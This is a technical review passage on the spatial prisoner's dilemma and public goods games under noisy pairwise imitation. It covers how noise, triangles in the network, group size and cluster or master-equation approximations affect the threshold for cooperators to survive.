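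The first-order effect of payoffs is zero at b = 1 and negative above it, so cooperators can survive above b = 1 only through effects of higher order in 1/K. Besides biasing individual comparisons, the payoffs must change how the players are arranged, for instance by building clusters faster than random copying does. This requires payoff differences that are not too small compared with K. At b = 1.03, cooperators persist up to K = 1.151. At that K, 70% of the strategy changes between a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and a defector with one still turn the defector into a cooperator.

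Only the copying function's value and slope at equal payoffs matter to the argument, as Wu and colleagues found for well-mixed populations. The value sets the rate of random copying and the slope sets the strength of selection, but neither can reverse the direction of selection. In *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) similarly found that, on lattices, making players more reluctant to change strategy left the condition for cooperation unaffected under pairwise comparison, though it hindered cooperators when players chose among themselves and all their neighbours. The argument also requires players to compare themselves with a direct neighbour. If the neighbours of a vacated site compete to fill it, as in death–birth updating, the rivals are two steps apart and their benefits no longer cancel.

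### When players copy each other's noise

So far every player has had the same K. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, gave each player its own K. When a player looks at a neighbour, the usual formula, with the player's own K, gives the probability of copying. Two independent draws with this probability decide whether the player takes over the neighbour's strategy and whether it takes over the neighbour's K. A player can therefore become a cooperator without changing how carefully it copies, or change how carefully it copies and keep its strategy.

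In this model a player's K does not directly affect their payoff, so a value of K spreads only if the players who hold it tend to earn more than their neighbours. Still, when the starting values of K included some at which cooperators and defectors could coexist, a single value always took over the population, even though both strategies survived. On large lattices with b = 1.05 and five starting values, this took about 1,000 sweeps. The largest K usually vanished first.

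The value of K closest to a particular value, K*, won, and K* depends on b. To find K* accurately, Szolnoki and colleagues ran two nearly equal values of K against each other on small lattices of 40 by 40 players, and repeated the run about 2,000 times. If the higher value wins more often, K* lies above the pair, and if the lower one does, K* lies below. The K* they found did not depend on the distance between the two values, or on the size of the lattice unless it was very small. It also did not change when the researchers slowed down the copying of K relative to the copying of strategies.

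K* was close to, but always somewhat lower than, the noise level that gives the most cooperators when everyone has the same K. Imitation thus led the population to a way of copying that was nearly the best for everyone. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov suggest that fluctuations, which matter more in spatial models, may account for the gap, but their results do not establish the reason.

Selection acts on K only while both strategies are present. In one run at b = 1.05, all the starting values of K were too high for cooperators to persist, and the cooperators were gone after 2,600 sweeps. From then on, all players earned nothing and copied one another's K with probability 1/2. Patches of players with the same K grew extremely slowly, and each K's chance of taking over the lattice equalled its share of the players when the cooperators died out. When players occasionally switched strategy at random,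 with probability 0.02, selection acted on K again even at b = 1.1, where cooperators can't survive by imitation alone, and it favoured a K of about 0.25.

In the stag hunt region, with b between 0.940 and 1, defectors survive at moderate noise. Within that range of noise, the lower of any two competing values of K won. K fell until it reached the edge of the range and everyone cooperated, so the population again reached the highest level of cooperation possible.

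On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, each player again has four neighbours. Here the final K could depend on the starting K. For b above about 1.18, the population always settled on the lowest available K, which fits the fact that low noise favours cooperators on this network. For lower b there were two possible end points. At b = 1.1, K moved in small steps to zero if it started below 0.038 and to 0.212 if it started above. When the starting population included values from both sides, it settled on 0.212.

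How far this result applies to real noise depends on what K represents. If K measures a player's willingness to risk adopting the strategy of a neighbour with a lower payoff, others might well copy it. If it measures random fluctuations in payoffs, players cannot copy it, and Szolnoki and colleagues acknowledge that noise may come from outside. They recommend K* as a reasonable value for simulations in which K has to be fixed. In preliminary runs they also let players copy each other's b. Lower values of b took over first, and the population settled on one K only afterwards. Imitation thus led players out of the prisoner's dilemma, towards games with less temptation.

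Later work has also let players differ in other parts of the copying rule. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026), players differ in how much weight they give their own payoff and how many neighbours they consult, and selection is weak. The paper varies how much information players use rather than K, but it addresses the similar question of whether differences between players can offset the effect of a network that disfavours cooperators. According to the title, they can.

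### Self-play and group games

Szabó and Tőke's original model included self-play, which removes the reasons for an optimum near K = 0.32. Without self-play, cooperation suffers at low noise because a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours. With self-play, the cooperator leads by 1 − (b − 1)k, where k is that number. In the corner example, the cooperator earns 3 and the defector 2.10, so at K = 0.01 the defector copies the cooperator almost every time. At high noise, border cooperators lead by the same expression on average. Because k is at most four, cooperators gain ground at every b below 1.25, and the threshold can't return to 1.

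With self-play, Szabó and Tőke's threshold fell from 1.8472 at K = 0.1 to 1.6644 at K = 0.5. Without self-play, the threshold rises from about 1.04 at K = 0.1 to a peak near K = 0.32 and is still 1.073 at K = 0.4. A peak there therefore seems unlikely with self-play, but two points aren't enough to tell whether the threshold peaks below K = 0.1 or rises again above K = 0.5.

An intermediate level of noise is also optimal when the sucker's payoff S is negative. In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) had pairs of neighbours on a square lattice play the public goods game, in which the shared pot is multiplied by r. Each player gets back r/2 for every unit it contributes, so a lone contributor makes a net loss when r is below 2, and S is negative. The r that cooperators needed to survive was lowest at an intermediate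 K and rose to 2 at both extremes of noise. At r = 2 a contributor gets back all it puts in and there is no dilemma, so this corresponds to a threshold of b = 1 in the weak game.

When each player instead formed a group of five with its four neighbours, and also took part in the groups centred on those neighbours, the optimum disappeared. The smaller K was, the smaller the r that cooperators needed. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó attribute this to indirect links between players who are not neighbours but belong to the same group, and so can affect each other's payoffs. These links have the same effect as the triangles that remove the optimum in two-player games. They saw the same change with larger groups on a honeycomb lattice, where each player has three neighbours, and on a random regular graph. A triangular lattice, which already has the triangles, had no optimum even for groups of two.

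Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, studied a public goods game on a square lattice in which players could differ in how well they passed on their strategies. As noise increased, the share of cooperators could rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depended on r, on whether the players differed, and on whether they updated simultaneously or one at a time.

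## Triangles in the network

The square lattice has no triangles: two players who are neighbours never have a neighbour in common. Other networks do, and on some of them cooperators survive a much larger temptation when noise is low. To separate the effect of triangles from the effect of having more neighbours, Szabó and colleagues and later Vukov and colleagues compared five networks in which everyone has exactly four neighbours:

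- *The square lattice*.
- *The lattice of four-player cliques*. Players form groups of four who all play one another, and each player has one further link to a player in a nearby group.
- *The kagome lattice*. Each player belongs to two triangles, which share only that player.
- *The random regular graph*. The links are random and short loops are rare, so the surroundings of any player look like a branching tree.
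- *The random graph of triangles*. Each player belongs to two triangles, as on the kagome lattice, but the triangles are joined to one another at random.

The clustering coefficient in the table is the proportion of pairs of a player's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma without self-play.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Upper threshold b_c2 as K goes to 0 | What happens as K grows |
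|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | 1 | rises to 1.078 near K = 0.32, then falls towards 1 |
| Four-player cliques | 1/2 | 1 | almost the same curve as on the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | 3/2 | falls steadily towards 1 |
| Random regular graph | 0 | 1 | peaks near K = 0.37, then falls towards 1 |
| Random graph of triangles | 1/3 | 3/2 | falls steadily towards 1 |

The lattice of cliques has the most triangles but behaves like the square lattice, which has none. Only the two networks with the high threshold have triangles that connect through shared players across the whole network. On the lattice of cliques, triangles share players only within each group of four, and a single link joins neighboring groups.

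### How a triangle of cooperators spreads

Vukov and colleagues explain the value 3/2 by following one triangle of cooperators in a population of defectors, on a network where triangles share single corners. Each of the three cooperators earns 2. One of them, A, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, D1 and D2, who each earn b from A. When noise is very low, D1 becomes a cooperator as soon as it compares itself with A, because A's payoff of 2 is more than b.

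| Player | Before any conversion | After D1 converts | After D2 converts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D1 | b | 1 | 2 |
| D2 | b | 2b | 2 |

After the first conversion, D2 has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, but A earns 3. If b is below 3/2, D2 converts when it compares itself with A. The second triangle then contains only cooperators, who earn 2 each, and the defectors next to them earn only b, so the process can repeat at the new corners.

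In the intermediate step, D1 earns only 1, less than any of its three defecting neighbours, so at very low noise it reverts as soon as it compares payoffs with one of them. Reversion is three times as fast as D2's conversion, so only one attempt in four succeeds. A failed attempt restores the original triangle, so another attempt can follow. On average, a new triangle forms at a given corner after about 12 sweeps.

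In the same situation with b above 3/2, D2 earns more than A, so A may copy D2 before D1 reverts. The other two cooperators of the original triangle then earn 1 each beside a defector who exploits them both, and the triangle collapses.

In the corner example on the square lattice, the next defector to be converted earns 2b and can copy only a cooperator who still earns 2, because it is not a neighbour of the cooperator whose payoff rises. In a triangle, the cooperator who has just gained a partner is a neighbour of both defectors.

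The four-player cliques fail for a similar reason. In a clique of cooperators everyone earns 3, enough to convert a defector connected by an outside link. The convert then earns 1, while its three defecting clique-mates each earn b from it. The cooperator across the link now earns 4, but none of these defectors is its neighbour, so the convert returns to defecting before any of them starts cooperating.

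On any network with four neighbours per player, the outcome as K goes to 0 can change only at a break point. A cooperator next to a defector earns at most 3, so the only break point between b = 1 and b = 2 is b = 3/2, where 2b equals 3. The outcome at vanishing noise must therefore be the same for every b between 1 and 3/2, and the threshold can't lie strictly between those values. *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2009) reports simulations of the kagome lattice at K = 0.01 that fit this. The share of cooperators stayed on a plateau as b rose, as long as cooperators survived.

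### Where growth stops

This mechanism would let cooperators take over the whole network, but their growth stops at defectors who stand between two branches of cooperating triangles. Such a defector has a cooperator in each of its two triangles and earns 2b, while the cooperators at the tips of the branches earn 2, so the defector doesn't copy them, and they may copy the defector.

On the kagome lattice, even a single growing cluster runs into itself, because six triangles surround each hexagon and branches that grow around it in opposite directions meet on the far side. On the random graph of triangles, such loops are long and rare, so a cluster that starts alone can keep branching. But in simulations that start from a random mixture, many clusters grow at once and block one another, so defectors survive on this graph too. Among the five networks, the random graph of triangles has the highest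 threshold at low noise.

Vukov and colleagues found this surprising, since researchers originally studied lattices because cooperators can form compact colonies on them. Compactness hinders the spread of triangles because it brings the branches back together.

Zero noise doesn't always give the most cooperators, even when the threshold there is high. Szolnoki and colleagues measured the share of cooperators on the kagome lattice for many combinations of b and K. For b above about 1.18, the share was highest at or close to K = 0. Below that, a second, higher peak appeared at a clearly positive K. They interpret the curve as a plateau created by the triangles plus the ordinary single peak of a lattice without them. These results contradict the 2005 paper, which had placed the greatest cooperation at b = 1 and K = 0.

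### Loops at higher noise

When K is above about 0.4, the random regular graph, which has almost no short loops, supports cooperators at a higher temptation than the other four networks. In Szabó and Fáth's comparison, it does better than the square lattice at every noise level shown, except in the limits where both thresholds return to 1. The random graph of triangles likewise does better than the kagome lattice.

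Loops hurt cooperation because they let a defector exploit two cooperators from the same cluster. Suppose b = 1.05 and a defector with one cooperating neighbour has just become a cooperator. It earns 1. On the random regular graph, its three defecting neighbours have no other link to the cluster and earn 1.05 each. If the new cooperator and the one it copied are part of a triangle, one of those three defectors is linked to both and earns 2.10. On a flat front of the square lattice, two of the three earn 2.10.

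| Where the newcomer is | Defecting neighbours earning 2.10 | Rate of reverting per sweep, K = 0.01 | Rate of reverting per sweep, K = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular graph | 0 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Triangle | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Flat front, square lattice | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

At K = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 is enough to make the new cooperator copy any defector it compares itself with, so the loops don't affect how soon it reverts. At K = 0.4, a lead of 0.05 hardly matters but a lead of 1.10 still does, so the new cooperator lasts longest where no loops raise its neighbours' earnings.

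The advantage of triangles shrinks as noise rises. The second defector in the triangle copies A with near certainty at very low noise, with probability 0.90 at K = 0.4 and 0.68 at K = 1.2. These figures cover only one step of the process, so they can't be used to predict the noise level at which the random regular graph overtakes the networks of triangles. *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity and the small-world property* (2024) also found that randomly connected players cooperated more than players on a regular network when the noise level was 1 and each player had four neighbours.

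Random connections also change how cooperators disappear. On the random regular graph, Vukov and colleagues found that the share of cooperators falls in proportion to b_c2 − b, an exponent of 1 instead of the 0.583 of two-dimensional lattices. The exponent differs because the number of players within a given number of steps roughly triples with each further step. Cooperation spreading from one colony therefore soon reaches players all over the network, and colonies meet one another about as often as their overall share would imply, as in a well-mixed population.

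The threshold is hard to measure despite the linear law, because fluctuations in the share of cooperators grow quickly as the share shrinks. Vukov and colleagues therefore needed up to four million players and a million sweeps. At low K, their result also depended on the size of the graph, which they attribute to the few short loops that a finite random graph always contains.

### The percolation conjecture

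In 2005 Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators survive at vanishing noise wherever overlapping triangles percolate, meaning that they span the whole network, provided the network is not one-dimensional. The conjecture covers lattices and random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and follows the Szabó–Tőke rule. They also suggested the converse, that cooperators survive in this limit only on such networks, and Szabó and Fáth repeat it in their review. Nobody has proved either claim. The worked example above applies to four neighbours and triangles that share one corner, and Szabó and Fáth say that other cases need a more complicated analysis.

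Szabó and colleagues supported the conjecture with preliminary simulations of further networks. Cooperators survived at low noise on the triangular lattice, with six neighbours, and on the square lattice with diagonal neighbours included. They died out on the honeycomb lattice, with three neighbours, and on the cubic lattice, with six, neither of which has triangles. Szabó and Szolnoki later found the same pattern on square lattices with 8 or 24 neighbours, where the threshold rose steadily as noise fell and ended above 1.

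The body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours does not belong on the supporting list, because it contains no triangles. Its sites are the corners and centres of cubes. Each corner's eight nearest neighbours are centres, and each centre's are corners, so two neighbours of the same site are never neighbours of each other. Szabó and colleagues report that cooperators also survived on this lattice. If their simulations used only those eight links, the result is a counterexample to the converse rather than evidence for the conjecture.

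The known exception is the chain, a ring on which each player has two neighbours on either side. Every three consecutive players form a triangle, and the triangles span the chain, yet the threshold falls to 1 as K goes to 0. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007) found that the abrupt switch between all cooperators and all defectors occurs only when K is above about 0.15. At lower noise, where the two can coexist, each dies out gradually at its own threshold. The two thresholds and the abrupt switch meet at about b = 1.05.

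On the chain at b = 1.03, therefore, only defectors survive when K is close to zero. Cooperators begin to survive at K = 0.079, take over completely as K rises further, and die out again when the noise is too high. The proposed explanation for their failure at low noise is that advancing fronts on a line can't avoid each other, whereas on a plane they can pass to one side.

They tested this by adding random links between distant players on the line, allowing each player at most five neighbours and rescaling payoffs to compensate. The abrupt switch disappeared as soon as they added links. Once the added links amounted to about 4% (±2%) of the original ones, the threshold at vanishing noise stayed above 1, as the conjecture predicts.

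Later tests used other games. In *Cooperation in regular lattices*, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) ran a public goods game at K = 0.001 in which each player earns only from the group made up of itself and its neighbours. Contributions are multiplied by r and shared among the G players in the group, so a player gets back less than it puts in from its own contribution when r/G is below 1. In that range, cooperators died out on the square lattice, but when r/G was above 1/2 they coexisted with defectors on the kagome lattice, the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours. *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2023) found that cooperation has a best noise level on the square lattice but not on the triangular one.

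Flores and colleagues got a different result on the honeycomb lattice from the one in 2005. A small number of cooperators survived at low noise for r/G between 1/2 and 1, although the lattice has no triangles. They survived in clusters that were left over from the random starting state and could neither grow nor be invaded. This contradicts the converse if survival alone counts, but not if cooperators must be able to spread. The game also differs from the weak prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator among defectors makes a loss.

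The number of triangles alone is a poor predictor of cooperation, as the lattice of cliques suggests. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, rewired networks step by step to change the clustering coefficient while keeping each player's number of neighbours fixed. Players updated simultaneously and copied their best-scoring neighbour. The final share of cooperators did not rise steadily with clustering, and networks derived from a ring ended with fewer cooperators than networks derived from a two-dimensional lattice with the same clustering. When half the players cooperated at first, ordered networks ended with more cooperators than random ones, but when only a tenth did, cooperation was more likely to die out altogether on the ordered networks.

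Under other copying rules, cooperation can survive without triangles. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, used Nowak and May's rule with eight neighbours and found that, at high temptation, the surviving cooperators on a random regular graph mostly formed stars, each a hub with eight cooperating neighbours who were not linked to one another. On the lattice, only solid rectangles of cooperators measuring at least 3 × 3 survived.

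### Games in groups

Playing the public goods game in overlapping groups of five removes the best noise level for cooperation on the square lattice. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to indirect links between members of the same group. Flores and colleagues show how strong these links are by counting shared groups. A player on the square lattice belongs to five groups, its own and those of its four neighbours. It shares two groups with each neighbour, two with each of the four players diagonally next to it, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line.

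Diagonal players therefore affect each other's payoffs as much as direct neighbours do. In terms of payoffs, the square lattice resembles one where each player has eight neighbours and triangles span the whole plane, although players still copy only their four direct neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues caution that the step-by-step argument for cooperating triangles does not itself carry over to group games, so the resemblance is an interpretation rather than a derived result.

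At each noise level, cooperators survived at a lower r/G in groups of five than in pairs, but they needed a slightly higher r/G to eliminate defectors completely.

Real triangles can be a disadvantage when games are played in groups. Flores and colleagues compared the square and kagome lattices at K = 0.001 and r/G = 0.8, with each player in five groups. About 54% of players cooperated on the square lattice and 22% on the kagome lattice. But when only 10% of players started as cooperators, cooperation survived on the kagome lattice and died out on the square lattice. A cluster of cooperators on the kagome lattice needs only a few members to survive, because each player shares three groups with every direct neighbour. On the square lattice the links are spread over more players, so a cluster has to be larger before its members support one another.

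In much larger groups, the shape of the network hardly matters because so many players share each group. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, ran the group game on the square lattice with 5 to 445 players per group. The value of r/G that cooperators needed kept falling as the groups grew, most of all when players copied only their four nearest neighbours. Unlike in two-player games, larger groups did not bring back the well-mixed result.

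Cooperation can also fail in large groups. In runs with 445 players per group and r/G = 0.6, where players could copy anyone from any of their groups, cooperators first spread and almost eliminated the defectors. The few remaining defectors then belonged to groups full of cooperators and earned more than anyone else, so other players copied them and cooperation collapsed completely.

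## Calculating the threshold

Simulations can measure b_c2 to five digits, but they don't explain why it has that value. Researchers have also tried to calculate it, using equations for how often small patterns of neighbouring players occur. These equations can't be exact, because changes in a small pattern depend on the players around it, who in turn depend on players further out. All the methods therefore stop at some pattern size and estimate how often larger patterns occur from the frequencies of smaller ones. They differ mainly in the size at which they stop.

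### The pair approximation

The well-mixed equation has one unknown, the share of cooperators ρ. The pair approximation adds a second, p(C,C), the probability that a player and a given neighbour both cooperate. The other pair probabilities follow from p(C,C) + p(C,D) = ρ and p(C,D) + p(D,D) = 1 − ρ. For example, if half the players cooperate and p(C,C) = 0.3, then p(C,D) = 0.2 and p(D,D) = 0.3. A cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability v = p(C,C)/ρ = 0.6, and a defector's neighbour cooperates with probability u = p(C,D)/(1 − ρ) = 0.4. In a random mixture, both probabilities would be 0.5.

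On the square lattice a copying attempt depends on eight players, so pairs alone don't settle its outcome. Szabó and Fáth give the rule for building larger groups out of pairs. For three players in a row with strategies s₁, s₂ and s₃, it is

p(s₁,s₂,s₃) ≈ p(s₁,s₂) p(s₂,s₃) / p(s₂)

This assumes that, given the middle player's strategy, the strategies of the players on either side are independent of each other. When the assumption is applied to all eight players, each of a cooperator's other three neighbours cooperates with probability v, and each of a defector's other three neighbours cooperates with probability u, independently of the rest.

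Take one transition, in which a defector X copies a cooperating neighbour Y. An attempt picks a defector and a cooperating neighbour with probability p(C,D). Let i be the number of cooperators among X's other three neighbours and j the number among Y's. These numbers occur with probability B_i(u) B_j(v), where B_i(u) is the binomial probability of i successes in three tries. X earns (1 + i)b and Y earns j, so X switches with probability

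W = 1 / (1 + exp[((1 + i)b − j)/K])

This case therefore raises the share of cooperators by p(C,D) B_i(u) B_j(v) W per sweep. With the numbers above, b = 1.05, K = 0.4, i = 0 and j = 2, the increase is 0.2 × 0.216 × 0.432 × 0.915, or about 0.017, so about 1.7% of all players convert in this way each sweep. Each conversion also turns 1 + i mixed pairs into cooperating pairs and 3 − i defecting pairs into mixed ones.

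In the reverse transition Y copies X, with probability 1 − W, and j cooperating pairs disappear. Summing both over the 16 combinations of i and j gives

dρ/dt = p(C,D) Σ B_i(u) B_j(v) (2W − 1)

dp(C,C)/dt = ½ p(C,D) Σ B_i(u) B_j(v) [(1 + i)W − j(1 − W)]

The factor ½ appears because the lattice has two pairs per player. One can integrate these equations over time from a random start, or solve directly for values at which both rates are zero. Szabó and Fáth point out that the direct method also gives unstable solutions, which a real population would leave after the slightest disturbance.

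The pair approximation predicts coexistence above b = 1, which the well-mixed equation rules out, but it greatly overestimates the threshold. As K goes to zero, it puts b_c2 at 2, whereas simulations give 1. The value of 2 comes from the case where cooperators are very rare. Then u is practically zero, so a defector next to a cooperator has no other cooperating neighbour and earns only b. For b between 1 and 2, a cooperator always beats that defector when it has two or three cooperating neighbours and always loses otherwise. Solving the equations in this limit gives v ≈ 0.6, at which the number of cooperators grows by about 12% per sweep. Above b = 2, only cooperators with three cooperating neighbours win, so v shrinks towards zero and cooperators die out. At K = 0.4, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.57, compared with 1.07277 in simulations.

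The pair approximation's error is in u. Cooperators form clusters even when they are rare, so a defector beside a cluster often touches two of its members and earns 2b. The approximation assumes that the second contact occurs by chance, with a probability that falls to zero as cooperators become rare.

### Larger clusters

The remedy is to track larger blocks. A 2×2 block has 16 possible patterns, which symmetry reduces to five unknowns. To estimate the probability of a 2×3 block, one multiplies the probabilities of its two overlapping 2×2 blocks and divides by the probability of the pair they share. A 2×2 block can contain a defector at the corner of a cluster and both of the cooperators it touches, so the equations now include the case that the pair approximation misses.

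Szabó and colleagues found that calculations with 2×2 and 3×3 blocks both reproduce the simulated peak in the threshold at moderate noise and its return to 1 at both extremes. At K = 0.4 the 3×3 calculation gives b_c2 = 1.0661, which is 0.0067 too low, or about 9% of the amount by which the simulated threshold exceeds 1. The 2×2 calculation also wrongly predicts that cooperation collapses suddenly at the threshold, whereas in simulations it fades out.

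Larger clusters aren't always more accurate. In the original 1998 model with self-play, at K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke compared clusters of two, four, five and six sites with their simulations. The two-site version was markedly less accurate than the others. The five-site version matched the simulations best within the range of coexistence, ahead of the six-site version, which required solving for 20 unknowns. But unlike the four- and six-site versions, it predicted a false jump at extinction. With eight neighbours per player, accuracy improved only slowly as the clusters grew. The computation also grows quickly, because each added site doubles the number of patterns, and a 3×3 block already has 512.

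The cluster size needed depends on the network. For networks where everyone has four neighbours, the table shows the smallest cluster that gave the right threshold at low noise, among the sizes tried by Szabó and colleagues and by Vukov and colleagues.

| Network | Threshold as K goes to 0 | Smallest successful cluster | Sizes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 1 | 4 sites | 2 |
| Four-player cliques | 1 | 8 sites | 4 |
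| Random regular graph | 1 | 11 sites | 2, 5, 8 |
| Kagome lattice | 3/2 | 3 sites | none |
| Random graph of triangles | 3/2 | 3 sites | none |

Three sites are enough on the last two networks because the growth of cooperation there depends on events within single triangles. A five-site cluster, formed by two triangles that share a corner, fits the simulations on the random graph of triangles at higher noise as well. On the kagome lattice it overestimates both the threshold and the share of cooperators because it leaves out the loops around the hexagons.

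The surprising result in the table is for the random regular graph. Szabó and Fáth had expected the pair approximation to be more accurate there than on a lattice, because two players in a tree-like network can influence each other along only one path. At high noise, the five- and eight-site approximations were indeed increasingly accurate. At low noise, both still predicted that cooperators survive, and only the 11-site approximation showed cooperation disappearing as K went to zero. Vukov and colleagues attribute this to long-range correlations, the absence of loops, or both. A likely reason is that the harmful pattern there, a defector between two branches of cooperators, spans more players than the corner of a square does.

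### Why no cluster gives the right exponent

When cooperators are rare, the equations for any finite cluster reduce to the form

dρ/dt ≈ a(b_c2 − b)ρ − cρ²

where a and c are constants. If c is positive, the share of cooperators settles at (a/c)(b_c2 − b), which is a power law with exponent 1. If c is negative, cooperation ends in a jump. Neither matches the exponent of 0.583 that simulations show on two-dimensional lattices. A larger cluster changes a, c and b_c2 but not the form of the equation.

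The equation that Villegas and Meloni derived for the same copying rule contains two terms that cluster equations lack, one for the spread of cooperation into neighbouring regions and one for chance. Cluster equations omit them because they describe an infinite population in which every pattern occurs exactly as often as expected in every region. Near extinction, however, some regions of the lattice hold a few colonies of cooperators, while others have lost all of theirs and can recover only when cooperators arrive from outside.

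The pair approximation gives a concrete measure of the problem. Szabó and Fáth show that, in this approximation, the correlation between players in a row falls off exponentially over a distance of

ξ = −1 / ln[(p(C,C) − ρ²) / (ρ(1 − ρ))]

At the cluster approximation's own threshold for K = 0.4, v is about 0.52 and ξ is about 1.5 sites. The true correlation length grows without limit near the true threshold, so a block of any fixed size eventually becomes too small. On the random regular graph, where simulations also give an exponent of 1, the cluster equations have the right form, and only the position of the threshold can be wrong.

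### Approximate master equations

A different way to improve on pairs is to sort the players by how many of their neighbours cooperate. Write C_m for the share of players who cooperate and have m cooperating neighbours, and D_m for the corresponding share of defectors. With four neighbours there are ten such classes. The pair approximation assumes that m follows a binomial distribution, whereas approximate master equations let the distribution take any shape. For cooperators with z neighbours they read

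dC_m/dt = −(C_m players who defect) + (D_m players who start cooperating) + β[(z − m + 1)C_{m−1} − (z − m)C_m] + γ[(m + 1)C_{m+1} − mC_m]

The first two terms describe players who change their own strategy. The others describe players who keep their strategy while a neighbour changes, which moves them up or down by one class. β is the average rate at which a cooperator's defecting neighbours start cooperating, and γ is the average rate at which its cooperating neighbours defect. The method is approximate because these averages ignore any correlation between a player's own m and that of its neighbours. Triangles create such correlations, so the method suits networks with few loops.

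*High-Accuracy Approximation of Evolutionary Pairwise Games on Complex Networks* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2023) applies equations of this type to the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. On regular networks and on networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of neighbours, the equations were more accurate than the standard pair methods and needed far less computing than simulation.

Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) used approximate master equations to derive some boundaries by hand in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, which had already appeared in *Physical Review E* in 2024. Players follow the Szabó–Tőke rule, and each earns only from the group made up of itself and its z neighbours. Contributing costs 1, and the pot is multiplied by r.

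At K = 0, only the sign of a payoff difference matters. A contributor with m contributing neighbours earns r(m + 1)/(z + 1) − 1, and a defector with m′ earns rm′/(z + 1), so the sign can change only where r equals z + 1 divided by a whole number. With four neighbours these values are 5, 5/2, 5/3 and so on. Cooperators die out below r = 5/2 in both the equations and the simulations. At very large K, the voter-model argument behind the weak-selection result gives a single boundary at r = z + 1, where a contributor gets back exactly what it contributed, with no coexistence on either side.

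Takiguchi and Nemoto also derived a bound that holds at any noise level. In a mixed pair, the contributor has at most z − 1 contributing neighbours and the defector has at least one. If the contributor earns less than the defector even then, cooperation must decline. For the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays 1 to give its partner r, the bound is r > z/(z − 2), which is 2 with four neighbours. This bound is weak, since the required benefit-to-cost ratio in simulations on the square lattice at K = 0.1 is near 48.

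They compared the equations with simulations of 100,000 players on a random regular graph, most run for 5,000 sweeps, and found mostly qualitative agreement. At low noise and r near 4, the simulated boundary was sharp, unlike the calculated one. They attributed this difference to the finite size of the simulated population and the limits of the approximation. Near a boundary, 5,000 sweeps may also be too few for the simulations to settle.

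At K = 0 and r above 5, the equations predict that some defectors survive permanently, but in the simulations the share of defectors fell as 1/t until a single group remained. A lone defector earns exactly 1 more than each contributor next to it, however large r is, but two adjacent defectors earn less than the contributors around them. Defectors therefore survive in groups of one or two, which wander and merge like the gangs Szabó and Tőke saw. The equations give a different result because two wandering groups may never meet on an infinite network without loops.

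When players also belong to their neighbours' groups, a similar regime occurs at K = 0 for r between 6.25 and 8.33. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó had classed it as full cooperation on the square lattice, but Takiguchi and Nemoto class it as coexistence. Both classifications can be right, because two random walkers are certain to meet eventually on a plane but not on an infinite tree.

When each player has four neighbours, an approximate master equation describes the five sites made up of a player and its neighbours. The five-site cluster approximation failed on the random regular graph at low noise, so the master equation may fail in the same way for the weak prisoner's dilemma.

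Another weakness is that the equations have mostly been solved numerically. Takiguchi and Hasegawa address this with a framework that replaces the classes with moments, the averages of m, m², m³ and so on among players of each type. The equation for each moment contains the next moment, so the set of equations never closes by itself. They close it at a chosen order by assuming that, at that order, players' own changes of strategy balance out in the steady state, without any contribution from their neighbours' changes.

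Closing at the second order reproduces the pair approximation exactly, which shows that pairs capture only the mean and the variance of m. In a standard epidemic model that works like the contact process, with four neighbours per player, the third order agreed well with simulations of 100,000 players, while the second order was slightly off. The fourth order came closer than the third to the full equations. In the third-order formula, the infection rate needed to sustain an epidemic is about 0.347 times the recovery rate, compared with 0.333 for pairs.

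That accuracy doesn't carry over to the imitation game at ordinary noise. The framework requires switching rates that are polynomial in m, and the Szabó–Tőke probability isn't. Takiguchi and Hasegawa could solve the game only at weak selection, where the probability is nearly linear. For K = 0.4 the equations still have to be solved by computer.

### Rigorous results

There appears to be no proof that cooperators persist under the Szabó–Tőke rule on an infinite square lattice at any b above 1 and fixed finite K, and none gives the value of b_c2. Without self-play, a cooperator in a mixed pair earns at most 3 and the defector at least b, so cooperators lose ground on average at every noise level once b exceeds 3. This crude upper bound on b_c2 lies outside the range of the prisoner's dilemma, which requires b to be below 2.

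*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) explains that most work on imitation rules has been empirical because the number of possible patterns is vast. Mathematicians have made more progress with other rules. In *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, Foxall and Lanchier (2016) studied players who update one at a time and always copy the neighbour with the largest payoff, without considering their own. Starting from a random mixture, cooperators never disappear in any number of dimensions if the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeds the temptation. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet that condition, and their theorem for it covers only a line where each player has two neighbours. On that line, the population freezes with both strategies present if 2R > T + P, which in the weak game holds for every b between 1 and 2.

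Two defectors between long blocks of cooperators form a frozen pattern. Each defector earns b, and its neighbours are a cooperator earning 1 and the other defector, also earning b, so it keeps defecting. The cooperator beside the pair has a defector earning b on one side and a cooperator earning 2 on the other, so it keeps cooperating. Under the Szabó–Tőke rule this pattern would not last, because the cooperator would sometimes compare itself with the defector, which earns more, and copy it. Cooperators on the same line then die out at any K, so the theorem, though rigorous, cannot be used to predict what happens under pairwise comparison.

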